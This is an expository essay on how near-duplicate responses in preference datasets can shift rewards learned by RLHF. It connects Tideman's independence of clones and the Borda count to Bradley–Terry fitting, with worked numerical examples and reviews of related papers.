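# Near-Duplicate Responses in Preference Learning and the Independence of Clones

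## Clones in elections and in preference datasets

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring function to these choices, then train the model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that answers one question many times tends to repeat itself in slightly different words, so some of its answers are effectively the same.

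Elections have a similar problem when two candidates stand for nearly the same thing. Voting theorists call such candidates clones and have worked out which voting rules let an added clone change the result. The Borda count, an old points system, is one of them, and the usual way of fitting scores to human choices behaves much like it.

### How comparisons become rewards

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to language models, describes the usual form of preference data. An annotator sees a prompt, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far, and says which of two responses to it is better. Some projects ask for a ranking of several responses instead, but developers often break the ranking into pairs afterwards. Either way, the dataset becomes a list of triples, each containing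 a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost.

A single win says little, because annotators disagree with one another and do not always agree with themselves. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, treats each choice as the toss of a weighted coin. Every response $x$ has a number $r(x)$, its reward, and the chance that an annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ is

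$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance.

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a number. Developers choose its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each triple contributes a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))})$, which is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and grows when the order is wrong. Training minimises the sum of these losses. Because the reward model works on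 text, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

The last step changes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the language model is a policy, written $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training; KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker and lets the policy chase reward harder.

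Rewards have no natural zero, so a reward of 2 has meaning only relative to other rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves each difference $r(x) - r(y)$ unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. The best policy also stays the same, because every policy's average reward rises by 5.

When a single annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough data will recover that annotator's reward function despite the noise in the choices. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, ICML 2025) studies the more realistic case in which each annotator has their own reward function. Each comparison goes to a randomly drawn annotator, and the dataset records the choice but not who made it. The data can therefore reveal only an average over annotators, and different populations can produce the same average.

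Suppose that response $a$ beats response $b$ in one comparison out of three. This could happen if every annotator values $b$ above $a$ by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). It could also happen if half the annotators value $b$ so much more that they almost always choose it, while the other half choose $a$ about two times in three. The mean reward gap between $a$ and $b$ is small in the first population and can be arbitrarily large in the second, yet the comparisons look identical. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that no algorithm can recover the mean reward in every case, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data.

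A reward model fitted to people who disagree is a compromise between their preferences. Voting rules also produce compromises from conflicting preferences, so it is reasonable to want reward learning to have the properties that theorists look for in voting rules. In this comparison, responses correspond to candidates and annotators to voters.

### Vote splitting and teaming

Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If 60 of 100 voters support A and 40 support B, A wins. If a copy of A is then added to the ballot and A's supporters divide evenly between the two, the count is 30, 30 and 40, and B wins, although 60 voters still prefer either version of A to B. This effect, called vote splitting, hurts the side that has the copy.

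*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an election from Tideman's schooldays. When he was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

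The Borda count fails in the opposite direction. Voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then a copy of B, called B′, joins the election, and every voter ranks it directly below B. Three ballots now read A, B, B′ and two read B, B′, A. A earns two points on each of the first three ballots and none on the other two, for a total of 6. B earns one point on each of the first three and two on each of the others, so it wins with 7, while B′ gets 2.

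No voter changed their ranking of A and B. Adding the copy gave B an extra point on all five ballots but gave A an extra point on only three, which was enough to overcome A's one-point lead. Theorists call this teaming. It gives a faction an incentive to nominate as many slightly inferior versions of its favourite as the rules allow.

Tideman needed a definition of clones that covered both kinds of failure and used only the ballots. He defined a set of clones as a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or ties an outsider with any member. Voters may rank the members in any order and may care a good deal about that order. Tideman based the definition on the idea that one would expect such ballots if the clones lay arbitrarily close together in some space in which voters locate the candidates.

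A voting rule is independent of clones if two conditions hold whenever clones are on the ballot:

- A member of the clone set wins if and only if some member of the set still wins after one of the members has left the ballot.
- A candidate outside the clone set wins if and only if that candidate still wins after any one of the clones has left the ballot.

The conditions only prevent the number of clones from affecting whether a clone wins or which non-clone wins. They don't restrict which clone wins. Plurality violates the conditions in the election with 100 voters, and Borda violates them in the election with five.

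Most rules that Tideman examined fail independence of clones. Those that satisfy it include the alternative vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate each round and transfers the votes, and his own ranked pairs rule, which settles head-to-head contests in order of margin and skips any result that contradicts those already settled. His 1987 proof for ranked pairs excluded certain ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a tie-breaking procedure that makes the rule independent of clones in those cases too.

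Tideman considered searching the ballots for clones, holding a preliminary contest within each clone set, and then applying any voting rule to the remaining candidates. He found this unsatisfying because a few changed ballots can determine whether a group counts as a clone set, and the outcome can change abruptly depending on whether the preliminary contest is held. This objection has more force for text than for elections, because similarity between two pieces of text is a matter of degree.

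### From a winner to a whole reward function

The link to language models is recent. In a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues listed independence of clones among the voting concepts most relevant to training chatbots. They observed that two restaurants are rarely clones, but two chatbot responses may quite commonly be very close to each other, and that some standard approaches to RLHF implicitly use Borda. They gave no count of near-duplicates in any real dataset. A year later, Procaccia and colleagues turned the suggestion into definitions and theorems, but they also said that their work supports no conclusion about how frequent clones are in practice.

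Their first problem was that the 1987 definition does not fit the data. It needs a full ranking from every voter, and a preference dataset has single choices between pairs, each one noisy. Two responses that every annotator values equally can have different records simply by chance. So they define clones by the responses and leave the ballots out of it. Each response has a vector of numbers that represents its important features, such as the embedding that a language model computes from the text, and the Euclidean distance between two vectors says how similar the responses are. An exact clone has the same vector as an existing response, and every annotator then gives the two the same reward. A near-duplicate, or approximate clone, has a vector very close to an existing one. A response with one adjective replaced by a synonym would be an example. (The same framework can treat a question together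 with its answer as the candidate, or even the model that wrote the answer. The single response is the simplest choice.)

The second change is that the whole reward function has to stay fixed. Tideman's criterion applies only to the winner, since that is what an election produces. Policy training uses the rewards of all the responses, including those far from the top, so its requirement is stricter than Tideman's.

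Exact independence of clones is the simpler of the two definitions. If we add a response with the same features as an existing one and refit the rewards, those two responses must receive equal rewards, and every original response must keep the reward it had before.

That is a weak guarantee for text, where a sampled response of any length is unlikely to recur word for word. The definition that matters in practice is robustness to approximate clones. Write $\hat r$ for the rewards fitted to a set of responses $\mathcal{M}$, and $\hat r'$ for the rewards fitted after a new response $x'$ has joined the set. A learning algorithm is robust if for every set $\mathcal{M}$ and every $\delta > 0$ there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever $x'$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

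$$|\hat r'(x) - \hat r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r'(z) - \hat r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in \mathcal{M}.$$

For any tolerance $\delta$ for changes in reward, however small, a robust algorithm has a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a near-duplicate within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response stays inside that tolerance. The first inequality means that the two near-duplicates get almost the same reward, and the second means that the rewards of the existing responses barely change. An exact clone is at distance zero, which is within every $\varepsilon$, so the changes it causes must be smaller than every $\delta$ and are therefore zero. Robustness to approximate clones thus implies exact independence of clones.

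This is a continuity condition, so it guarantees that a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists without indicating its size. An algorithm could satisfy the definition and still react strongly to every paraphrase a person would actually write, if all of those paraphrases were farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original response. The order of the quantifiers also matters. Procaccia and colleagues allow $\varepsilon$ to depend on the set of responses, and they state their results for that version. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single $\varepsilon$ that must work for every finite set, which is more demanding.

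The reward scale has no fixed zero point, which also causes a small problem when comparing models. To obtain a unique solution, Procaccia and colleagues add a slight penalty on squared rewards to the standard fit, which makes the rewards average zero. For example, with a single annotator and two responses whose fitted rewards are 1 and −1, adding an exact copy of the lower-reward response shifts the rewards to roughly 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3. Both original rewards rise by about a third, which the definition counts as a change, but every predicted choice stays the same. Audits that compare two reward models should therefore use the differences between rewards, or align the two scales first.

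### What the definitions assume

Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $K$, the rewards an annotator gives to two responses differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. If $K = 2$ and two responses are 0.05 apart, each annotator's rewards for them differ by at most 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who compares them directly then picks the better one at most 52.5% of the time, and the two responses' chances of being picked over any third response differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. A near-duplicate therefore adds almost no information about what people want, which is the reason for requiring that it change almost nothing.

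Whether the assumption holds depends on the features. Two medical answers that differ in one digit of a dose may be very close in an embedding space even though every competent annotator sees a large difference between them. A large enough $K$ can accommodate any finite number of such pairs, but then the reassuring figures in the last paragraph no longer hold. The theory takes the feature space as given and includes no check that responses close together in it also seem similar to annotators.

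The definition's other assumption is that the dataset is representative, meaning that for every pair of responses $x$ and $y$, the share of comparisons $x$ wins equals the true probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $x$. Without this assumption, adding a near-duplicate could change the rewards for a good reason. Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons between $x$ and $y$, and we add a near-duplicate of $x$ with ten more comparisons against $y$. We then have twenty observations of practically the same contest, and the estimate should change because it has improved. A representative dataset has no sampling error to correct, so any change in the rewards comes from the mere presence of the duplicate.

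Real preference data are far from this. When developers sample new responses for each comparison, every response appears once, and the observed win rate for a pair is either 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so such a dataset cannot be literally representative. Procaccia and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to assume enough comparisons for every pair of language model responses. Their theorems describe how a learning algorithm behaves without noise, but practitioners also have to deal with noise.

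The reversal in the five-voter election does not carry over directly to preference datasets. B overtook A in that election because every voter placed the copy below B. In a preference dataset, an exact copy has the same reward as the original, so annotators who compare the two choose each half the time. If each gets half a point per voter for that comparison, A scores 6 and B and its copy score 4.5 each, so A stays ahead. With only two distinct responses, no number of exact copies can reverse the order under this count. This is no longer guaranteed with three distinct responses, and Procaccia and colleagues use an example of that size to prove that the standard fit fails both definitions.

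## Why duplicated responses change the learned reward

The Bradley–Terry loss has no term for similarity between responses, so duplicates affect the rewards indirectly, by changing what each response is compared with. A response's fitted reward depends on its average result against all the responses it is compared with, so adding many copies of one of them can raise or lower that reward even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

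### Rewards follow average win rates

Suppose annotators choose response $x$ over response $z$ in a share $p$ of comparisons, while the current rewards predict a share $s = \sigma(r(x) - r(z))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The average loss per comparison is $-p \log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$. Its derivative with respect to $r(x)$ is $s - p$, the predicted share minus the observed one. If the rewards predict 70% and annotators choose $x$ 60% of the time, the derivative is $+0.1$, so training lowers $r(x)$. With no other responses in the data, training would continue until the two shares matched.

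With more responses, one number $r(x)$ has to serve against every opponent. Write $D$ for the comparison distribution, from which developers draw the responses they show to annotators, and $P(x \succ z)$ for the chance that a random annotator prefers $x$ to $z$. Assume that both members of a pair come independently from $D$, that the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and that each response can take any reward. The loss is then

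$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z \sim D}\big[P(x \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(x) - r(z))\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to one reward is the slope for a single pair, averaged over opponents:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x)} = D(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(x) - r(z)) - P(x \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response that $D$ can produce, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(x \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(x) - r(z))\big].$$

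The left side is the average win rate of $x$, which is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from $D$, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The right side is the average win rate that the rewards predict. Training makes the two averages equal, although the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

To get from this equality to a ranking, define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, which increases with $t$. The average win rate of every response $x$ is $f(r(x))$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. The Borda count also credits candidates for each opponent they beat, so the fit ranks responses by their Borda scores.

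Halpern and colleagues trace the equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. They follow it through Bradley and Terry and several later rediscoveries to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who restated the ranking result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

The reward of a response that wins every comparison would grow to infinity, which is one reason for adding the small penalty on squared rewards. Procaccia and colleagues show that the penalty adds a multiple of $r(x)$ to the right side of the equality. (They give the multiple as $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, but differentiating their loss gives $\lambda/m$ for $m$ responses.) The extra term also rises with the reward, so the ranking does not change.

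The independent draws matter more for real datasets. Suppose developers pair some responses only with weak opponents and others only with strong ones. Each response's average observed win rate still matches its average predicted win rate, but the averages are over different opponents, so raw win rates don't give a fair ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret a response's average win rate as its percentile rank within the comparison set, averaged over annotators, provided every annotator always picks the response they value more. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses. The middle one beats one response and ties with itself, so it sits at the 50th percentile. If seven copies of the worst response are added, the middle one beats eight of the ten responses and ties with itself, so it rises to the 85th percentile even though the annotator values it no more than before.

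The average of the annotators' own values would not change in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared mean values with average win rates in a small synthetic experiment on numbers between 0 and 1. Annotators valued each number below 0.8 at face value, while a coin toss hidden from the model decided whether a larger number was worth double or nothing. The alternative 0.9 has a mean value of 0.9, higher than anything below 0.8, but its average win rate is 0.5, the same as that of 0.4. The fitted rewards closely followed the win rates rather than the mean values.

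### Three responses and one copy

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust with a population of three types of annotator and three responses. Each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model, with these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| b | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| c | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

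The logarithms make the choice probabilities easy to read off. An annotator with rewards ln 100 and ln 10 for two responses picks the better one with probability 100/110, or about 0.909. With rewards ln 100 and ln 1 the probability is 100/101, or about 0.990. Averaging over the three types gives

$$P(a \succ b) = 0.4 \times 0.909 + 0.3 \times 0.909 + 0.3 \times 0.010 = 0.64,$$

$$P(b \succ c) = 0.4 \times 0.909 + 0.3 \times 0.010 + 0.3 \times 0.909 = 0.64,$$

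$$P(a \succ c) = 0.4 \times 0.990 + 0.3 \times 0.091 + 0.3 \times 0.091 = 0.45.$$

Each response's score is the sum of its win rates, including 0.50 against itself. The last column shows the score after adding an exact clone of c to the set.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Score | Score with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
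| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c adds a second comparison against c to every row. Response a gains 0.45 from it and b gains 0.64, so b now ranks first. The copy is an exact clone, so the fit violates even the exact version of independence of clones.

The proof needs only the scores, but the rewards are easy to compute. With a negligible penalty, the fitted rewards of a, b and c are about 0.12, 0 and −0.12. After the copy is added, they are about 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09, and the copy has the same reward as c. The reward of a was 0.12 above that of b and is now 0.10 below it, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers a to b falls from 53% to about 48%. The true figure is 64% in both datasets, so the fit was already well off before the copy was added, but now it also predicts the wrong preference. A gap of 0.1 is small, although policy training can magnify small gaps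 when $\beta$ is large.

Copying c helped b, whereas in teaming the copied candidate's own side gains. Response c's average win rate rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, because it ties with its own copy. Duplicating b instead gives scores of 2.23 for a, 2.00 for b and 1.77 for c, which widens a's lead. Someone who wanted to promote b in this dataset would therefore do better to add many versions of c, the response that b beats most often. An auditor who looked only for copies of the winning response would miss this manipulation.

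How many copies are needed depends on how crowded the comparison set already is. Let $q$ be the share of c and its copies in the comparison distribution. Against a or b as the opponent, a's win rate is 0.139 higher than b's. Against c it is 0.189 lower. The difference between their average win rates is therefore

$$0.139\,(1 - q) - 0.189\,q,$$

and b overtakes a once $q$ exceeds $0.139/0.328$, or about 42%. With one response of each kind $q$ is 33%, and a single copy of c raises it to 50%. If the set holds ten versions of a and ten of b, it takes fifteen versions of c to reverse the order. The threshold doesn't depend on how the rest of the set divides between a and b. Below it the order holds, but each additional copy of c still narrows the gap.

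### When duplicates are harmless

Duplicates do not change the learned reward if a single Bradley–Terry model generated all the choices and the reward model can express its reward function $r^*$. Then $P(x \succ z) = \sigma(r^*(x) - r^*(z))$ for every pair. Substituting $r^*$ into the derivative makes the bracket zero for each opponent separately, so how often each opponent appears does not matter. With a negligible penalty, the fitted reward equals $r^*$ up to an additive constant, both before and after duplication.

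Annotators who disagree do not usually produce such data, even if each of them follows a Bradley–Terry model. In the example above, a beats b and b beats c, each at odds of 1.77 to 1. Under a single Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so a would have to beat c at 3.14 to 1, or 76% of the time. In fact, a beats c 45% of the time. No set of three rewards can match all three win rates, and the comparison distribution determines how the fit divides the error among them.

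Disagreement among annotators is also harmless when there are only two kinds of response. If annotators prefer kind A to kind B with probability $p$, and the responses within each kind are exact clones, then a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$ reproduces every win rate in the dataset, however many copies there are. Adding copies therefore changes neither the gap nor the ranking. Near-duplicates have slightly different win rates, so adding them could still reverse the ranking when the two kinds are almost tied.

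With three or more kinds, the test for a possible reversal comes from writing out the difference between two average win rates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(x \succ z) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

If $x$ has at least as high a win rate as $y$ against every opponent, duplicates cannot put $y$ ahead. But if $x$ does better against some opponents and $y$ does better against others, adding enough copies of an opponent against which the lower-ranked response does better will reverse their order.

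The published counterexample contains a majority cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), but win rates can cross without one. Suppose 100 annotators always choose the response they rank higher. Of these, 55 rank the responses a > b > c, 30 rank them b > c > a, 10 rank them a > c > b and 5 rank them b > a > c. Response a beats b by 65 to 35 and c by 70 to 30, while b beats c by 90 to 10. The scores are 1.85 for a and 1.75 for b, but adding one copy of c changes them to 2.55 and 2.65. A response that wins every head-to-head vote can therefore lose first place when a weak response is duplicated, because a rival beats the weak response by a larger margin.

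The same mechanism operates when the added response is not a near-duplicate. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), using synthetic preferences over options called R, B and G. When they trained with R and B alone, the RLHF policy gave almost no probability to R and favoured B, the majority's choice. When they included G, the policy put nearly all its probability on R. Because G was not a clone of either option, the experiment shows how much the set of responses being compared can matter, but not how often near-duplicates would cause such a large change.

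Duplicates can change the size of the reward gaps even if no win rates cross. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. Response a does better than b against every opponent, so duplicates can't move it below b. But a Bradley–Terry model that matched both 70% rates would require a to beat c 84% of the time. Because the actual rate is 80%, adding one copy of c reduces the fitted gap between a and b from 0.76 to 0.71. Robustness to approximate clones also rules out changes like this.

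A result by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers a large class of data in which duplicates can change the gaps between learned rewards but not the ranking. They assume that each response has a mean value, and that the variation around this mean is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. Under a mild further condition on that distribution, the fit ranks responses by mean value. An exact clone violates the independence assumption, because annotators who like the original like the copy just as much. The ranking still holds because the win rate in each pair depends only on the difference between the two means, so a response with a higher mean never has a lower win rate against the same opponent. This kind of variation resembles careless or inconsistent judgement. Lasting differences in taste pose a greater risk to the ranking, because they make some annotators prefer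 a whole family of responses that others dislike.

Some developers replace the split of opinion on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the rewards. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. Under Copeland, a stays first in the example with 100 annotators because it wins all its contests, however many copies of c there are. But a copy can still change the result in the majority cycle, where the three responses start tied with one win and one loss each. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win and sole first place.

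None of these works measures how often win rates cross in human preference data. A developer can estimate this frequency only where annotators have compared the same responses, or the same clusters of responses, many times.

### When the reward model is too simple

In the derivation, each response's reward could vary independently of the others. A real reward model computes all rewards from one set of parameters, so changing one response's reward changes others too. Duplicates can therefore affect the learned reward even when the annotators agree completely.

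Suppose three responses differ only in length, with lengths 0 (short), 1 (medium) and 2 (long). Every annotator has the same reward function, which gives 1 to the medium response and 0 to the other two. The reward model can only multiply length by a number $\theta$. The comparisons between short and medium push $\theta$ up, and those between medium and long push it down by the same amount, so the fitted value is $\theta = 0$.

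Copying the short response creates a second pair that favours greater length, while only one pair favours less. The fit moves to $\theta \approx 0.08$ and ranks the responses long, medium, short. Copying the long response instead gives $\theta \approx -0.08$ and the opposite ranking. Whether the reward model favours long or short responses therefore depends on which of two equally poor responses was duplicated. Adding a second parameter, for squared length, would let the model represent the annotators' rewards exactly, and the copies would again have no effect.

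Halpern and colleagues describe a related theorem that Ge and others proved in 2024. When rewards are linear in fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers it. This holds for a broad family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer classes of reward model. The explanation is the same as for duplicates, although these theorems do not involve them. One set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the most frequent kinds of comparison can outweigh a unanimous preference on a pair. Adding duplicates makes one kind of comparison more common.

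The theorems prove that such cases exist without showing that they are typical. A large neural network can express far more than a single slope, but it has to learn from few comparisons per prompt and generalize to prompts it has never seen. Only experiments can show how much sensitivity to duplicates this adds in practice.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Some preference data record an annotator's favourite among three or more responses. This happens, for example, when a model suggests several replies to a customer service agent and the agent sends one of them. The usual model for such data extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to a set $Y$ of options:

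$$P(\text{choose } y \text{ from } Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}.$$

Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this property is wrong for text, using an example in which the responses are guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of a population loves dogs and half loves cats, "dog" and "cat" should have equal rewards. If "feline" is then added with the same reward, the formula predicts that only a third of people will choose "dog". But the dog lovers would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

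The error can reverse a clear majority. If 60% of annotators prefer responses of kind A, 40% prefer kind B, and all of them choose from two versions of A and one of B, the choices split 30%, 30% and 40%, like the votes in the plurality election with a cloned candidate. The fit reproduces these shares by giving B a reward $\ln(40/30) = 0.29$ higher than either version of A. If the same annotators saw only one response of each kind, A's reward would be $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ higher than B's. Duplicates can therefore reverse the ranking even with only two kinds of response, whereas in pairwise data they are harmless in that case.

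Xu and colleagues work out when this happens in general. They assume that annotators are indifferent between responses of the same kind, that the reference policy samples the $n$ options independently, and that the reward model has one reward for each kind. Let $\zeta$ be the share of kind A among the sampled responses and $p$ the share of annotators who prefer it. With unlimited data, the fit ranks B above A whenever

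$$p < \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

The right side is the average fraction of options that belong to A, among sets that contain both kinds. This is how often a person choosing at random from those sets would pick A. The fitted rewards are equal when annotators choose A at this rate. If they choose A less often, A gets the lower reward, even when most of them prefer it.

For pairs, the threshold is one half whatever the value of $\zeta$, so the response that most people prefer gets the higher reward. For three options the threshold is $(1 + \zeta)/3$, and for very large sets it approaches $\zeta$. If the reference policy produces A 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% support with three options and 66% with four. Perversely, the more reliably the reference policy already produces the responses people want, the more support those responses need to keep the higher reward.

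Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 60% support for A and a reference policy that produced A 80% of the time. Training on pairs led to policies that produced A, while training on larger sets led to policies that produced B. The same threshold applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the choices without fitting a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues also analyse two methods that can fail on ordinary pairs because they tie a response's score to its output probability, which equivalent responses must split.

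They then tested for the effect in a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The single prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and the responses came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4, which tended to add information. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to pick the best concise answer 30% of the time and the most informative one 70% of the time. Each of the two training sets had 800 queries. One set used one response from each model, and the other used one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

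The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both settings. After training on pairs, the reward model matched the annotators' choice in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs, which is close to the maximum for any fixed ranking of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responses. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

The order reversed because three of the four options came from GPT-4. Random choice would select one of those three 75% of the time, but the annotators did so only 70% of the time. If they had picked GPT-4 responses 80% of the time, the formula would have ranked the responses correctly even with four options. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate majority preference can be reversed in a set that the experimenters filled with similar responses. Xu and colleagues used simulated annotators and report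 results for one prompt, although they say that other prompts gave similar results.

They suggest converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The 30, 30, 40 example shows one. If the chosen response counts as beating each of the others, the first version of A beats B 30 times and loses to it 40 times. The 30 annotators who chose the second version also prefer the first version to B, but the pairs derived from their choice don't include that comparison, so the fitted gap is still $\ln(4/3)$ in favour of B.

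Collecting complete rankings solves this particular problem. All 60 annotators who prefer A then place both versions of A above B, so converting the rankings into pairs gives each version a 60 to 40 win over B. Asking about separate pairs from the start has the same effect. Either change produces ordinary pairwise comparisons, in which duplicates can still reverse the order if there are three or more kinds of response whose win rates cross.

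## How response sampling produces near-duplicates

Annotators can compare only the responses that developers show them, and developers usually sample these from language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering a prompt. Many samples therefore differ only in their wording, the order of their explanation or a little added detail. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see depends on the model's tendencies, a few sampling settings and how developers choose which responses to compare.

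### How developers generate candidates

Developers typically compare two responses per prompt, either from two models or from one model under different settings (Zhao and Jun, 2026, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*). The main setting is temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature $T$, it picks each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Another setting, top-p, limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Zhao and Jun used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95 when they drew eight responses per prompt to test their reward models.

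Suppose a model answers a prompt in way A 80% of the time and in way B otherwise. Two independent samples are both A 64% of the time and both B 4% of the time. Annotators who see these pairs are choosing between wordings of the same answer, and only the remaining 32% of pairs compare A with B.

Some projects collect longer lists. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses and turned each ranking into every possible pair. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and each response is compared with the other eight, which is close to the setting the theorems assume. If three of the nine are versions of one answer, three of the eight comparisons for each of the other six responses are with that answer. If the list had only one version, it would be one of six comparisons.

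Developers can also sample from a pool of models. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of preference datasets, describes UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 prompts with four responses each. Its pool includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Falcon, MPT and several variants of LLaMA. GPT-4 rated every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If a developer converts such ratings into pairwise preferences, a tiny difference in score between two near-duplicates is recorded as a preference for one of them.

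A pool of responses that starts out varied may become less so during a conversation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes an example in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. For the first turn, PRISM's creators sampled responses from 21 models at temperature 1. In later turns, all the candidates came from the model whose first answer the annotator had preferred.

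Another recipe samples its candidates from the policy during training. The developer draws $n$ responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, keeps the best and worst as a pair, trains on these pairs and repeats with the new policy. With eight samples from the 80% model above, both A and B appear for 83% of prompts. If the reward model separates A from B clearly, those prompts yield a useful contrast. Once training has raised A to 95%, both appear for only 34% of prompts. For the rest, each pair contains two versions of the same answer, which may differ only in length or phrasing.

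Preference training is likely to narrow the policy in this way. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two answers start at 50% each, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 2$, the one with the higher reward ends up at 88%, and the chance that two samples give the same answer rises from 50% to 79%. If the developer uses the trained policy to generate the next dataset, that dataset will contain more repetition than the last.

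Some candidate responses are written by people rather than sampled from a model. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, a 2026 dataset paper, describes 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the preferred answer. Each prompt has on average 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses, and the rejected ones come from several models. If two rejected answers are near-duplicates, the dataset in effect records the same preference for the expert's answer twice. The larger risk is that a reward model trained on such pairs learns to recognise expert prose, since any trait that distinguishes expert prose from model prose predicts most of the labels.

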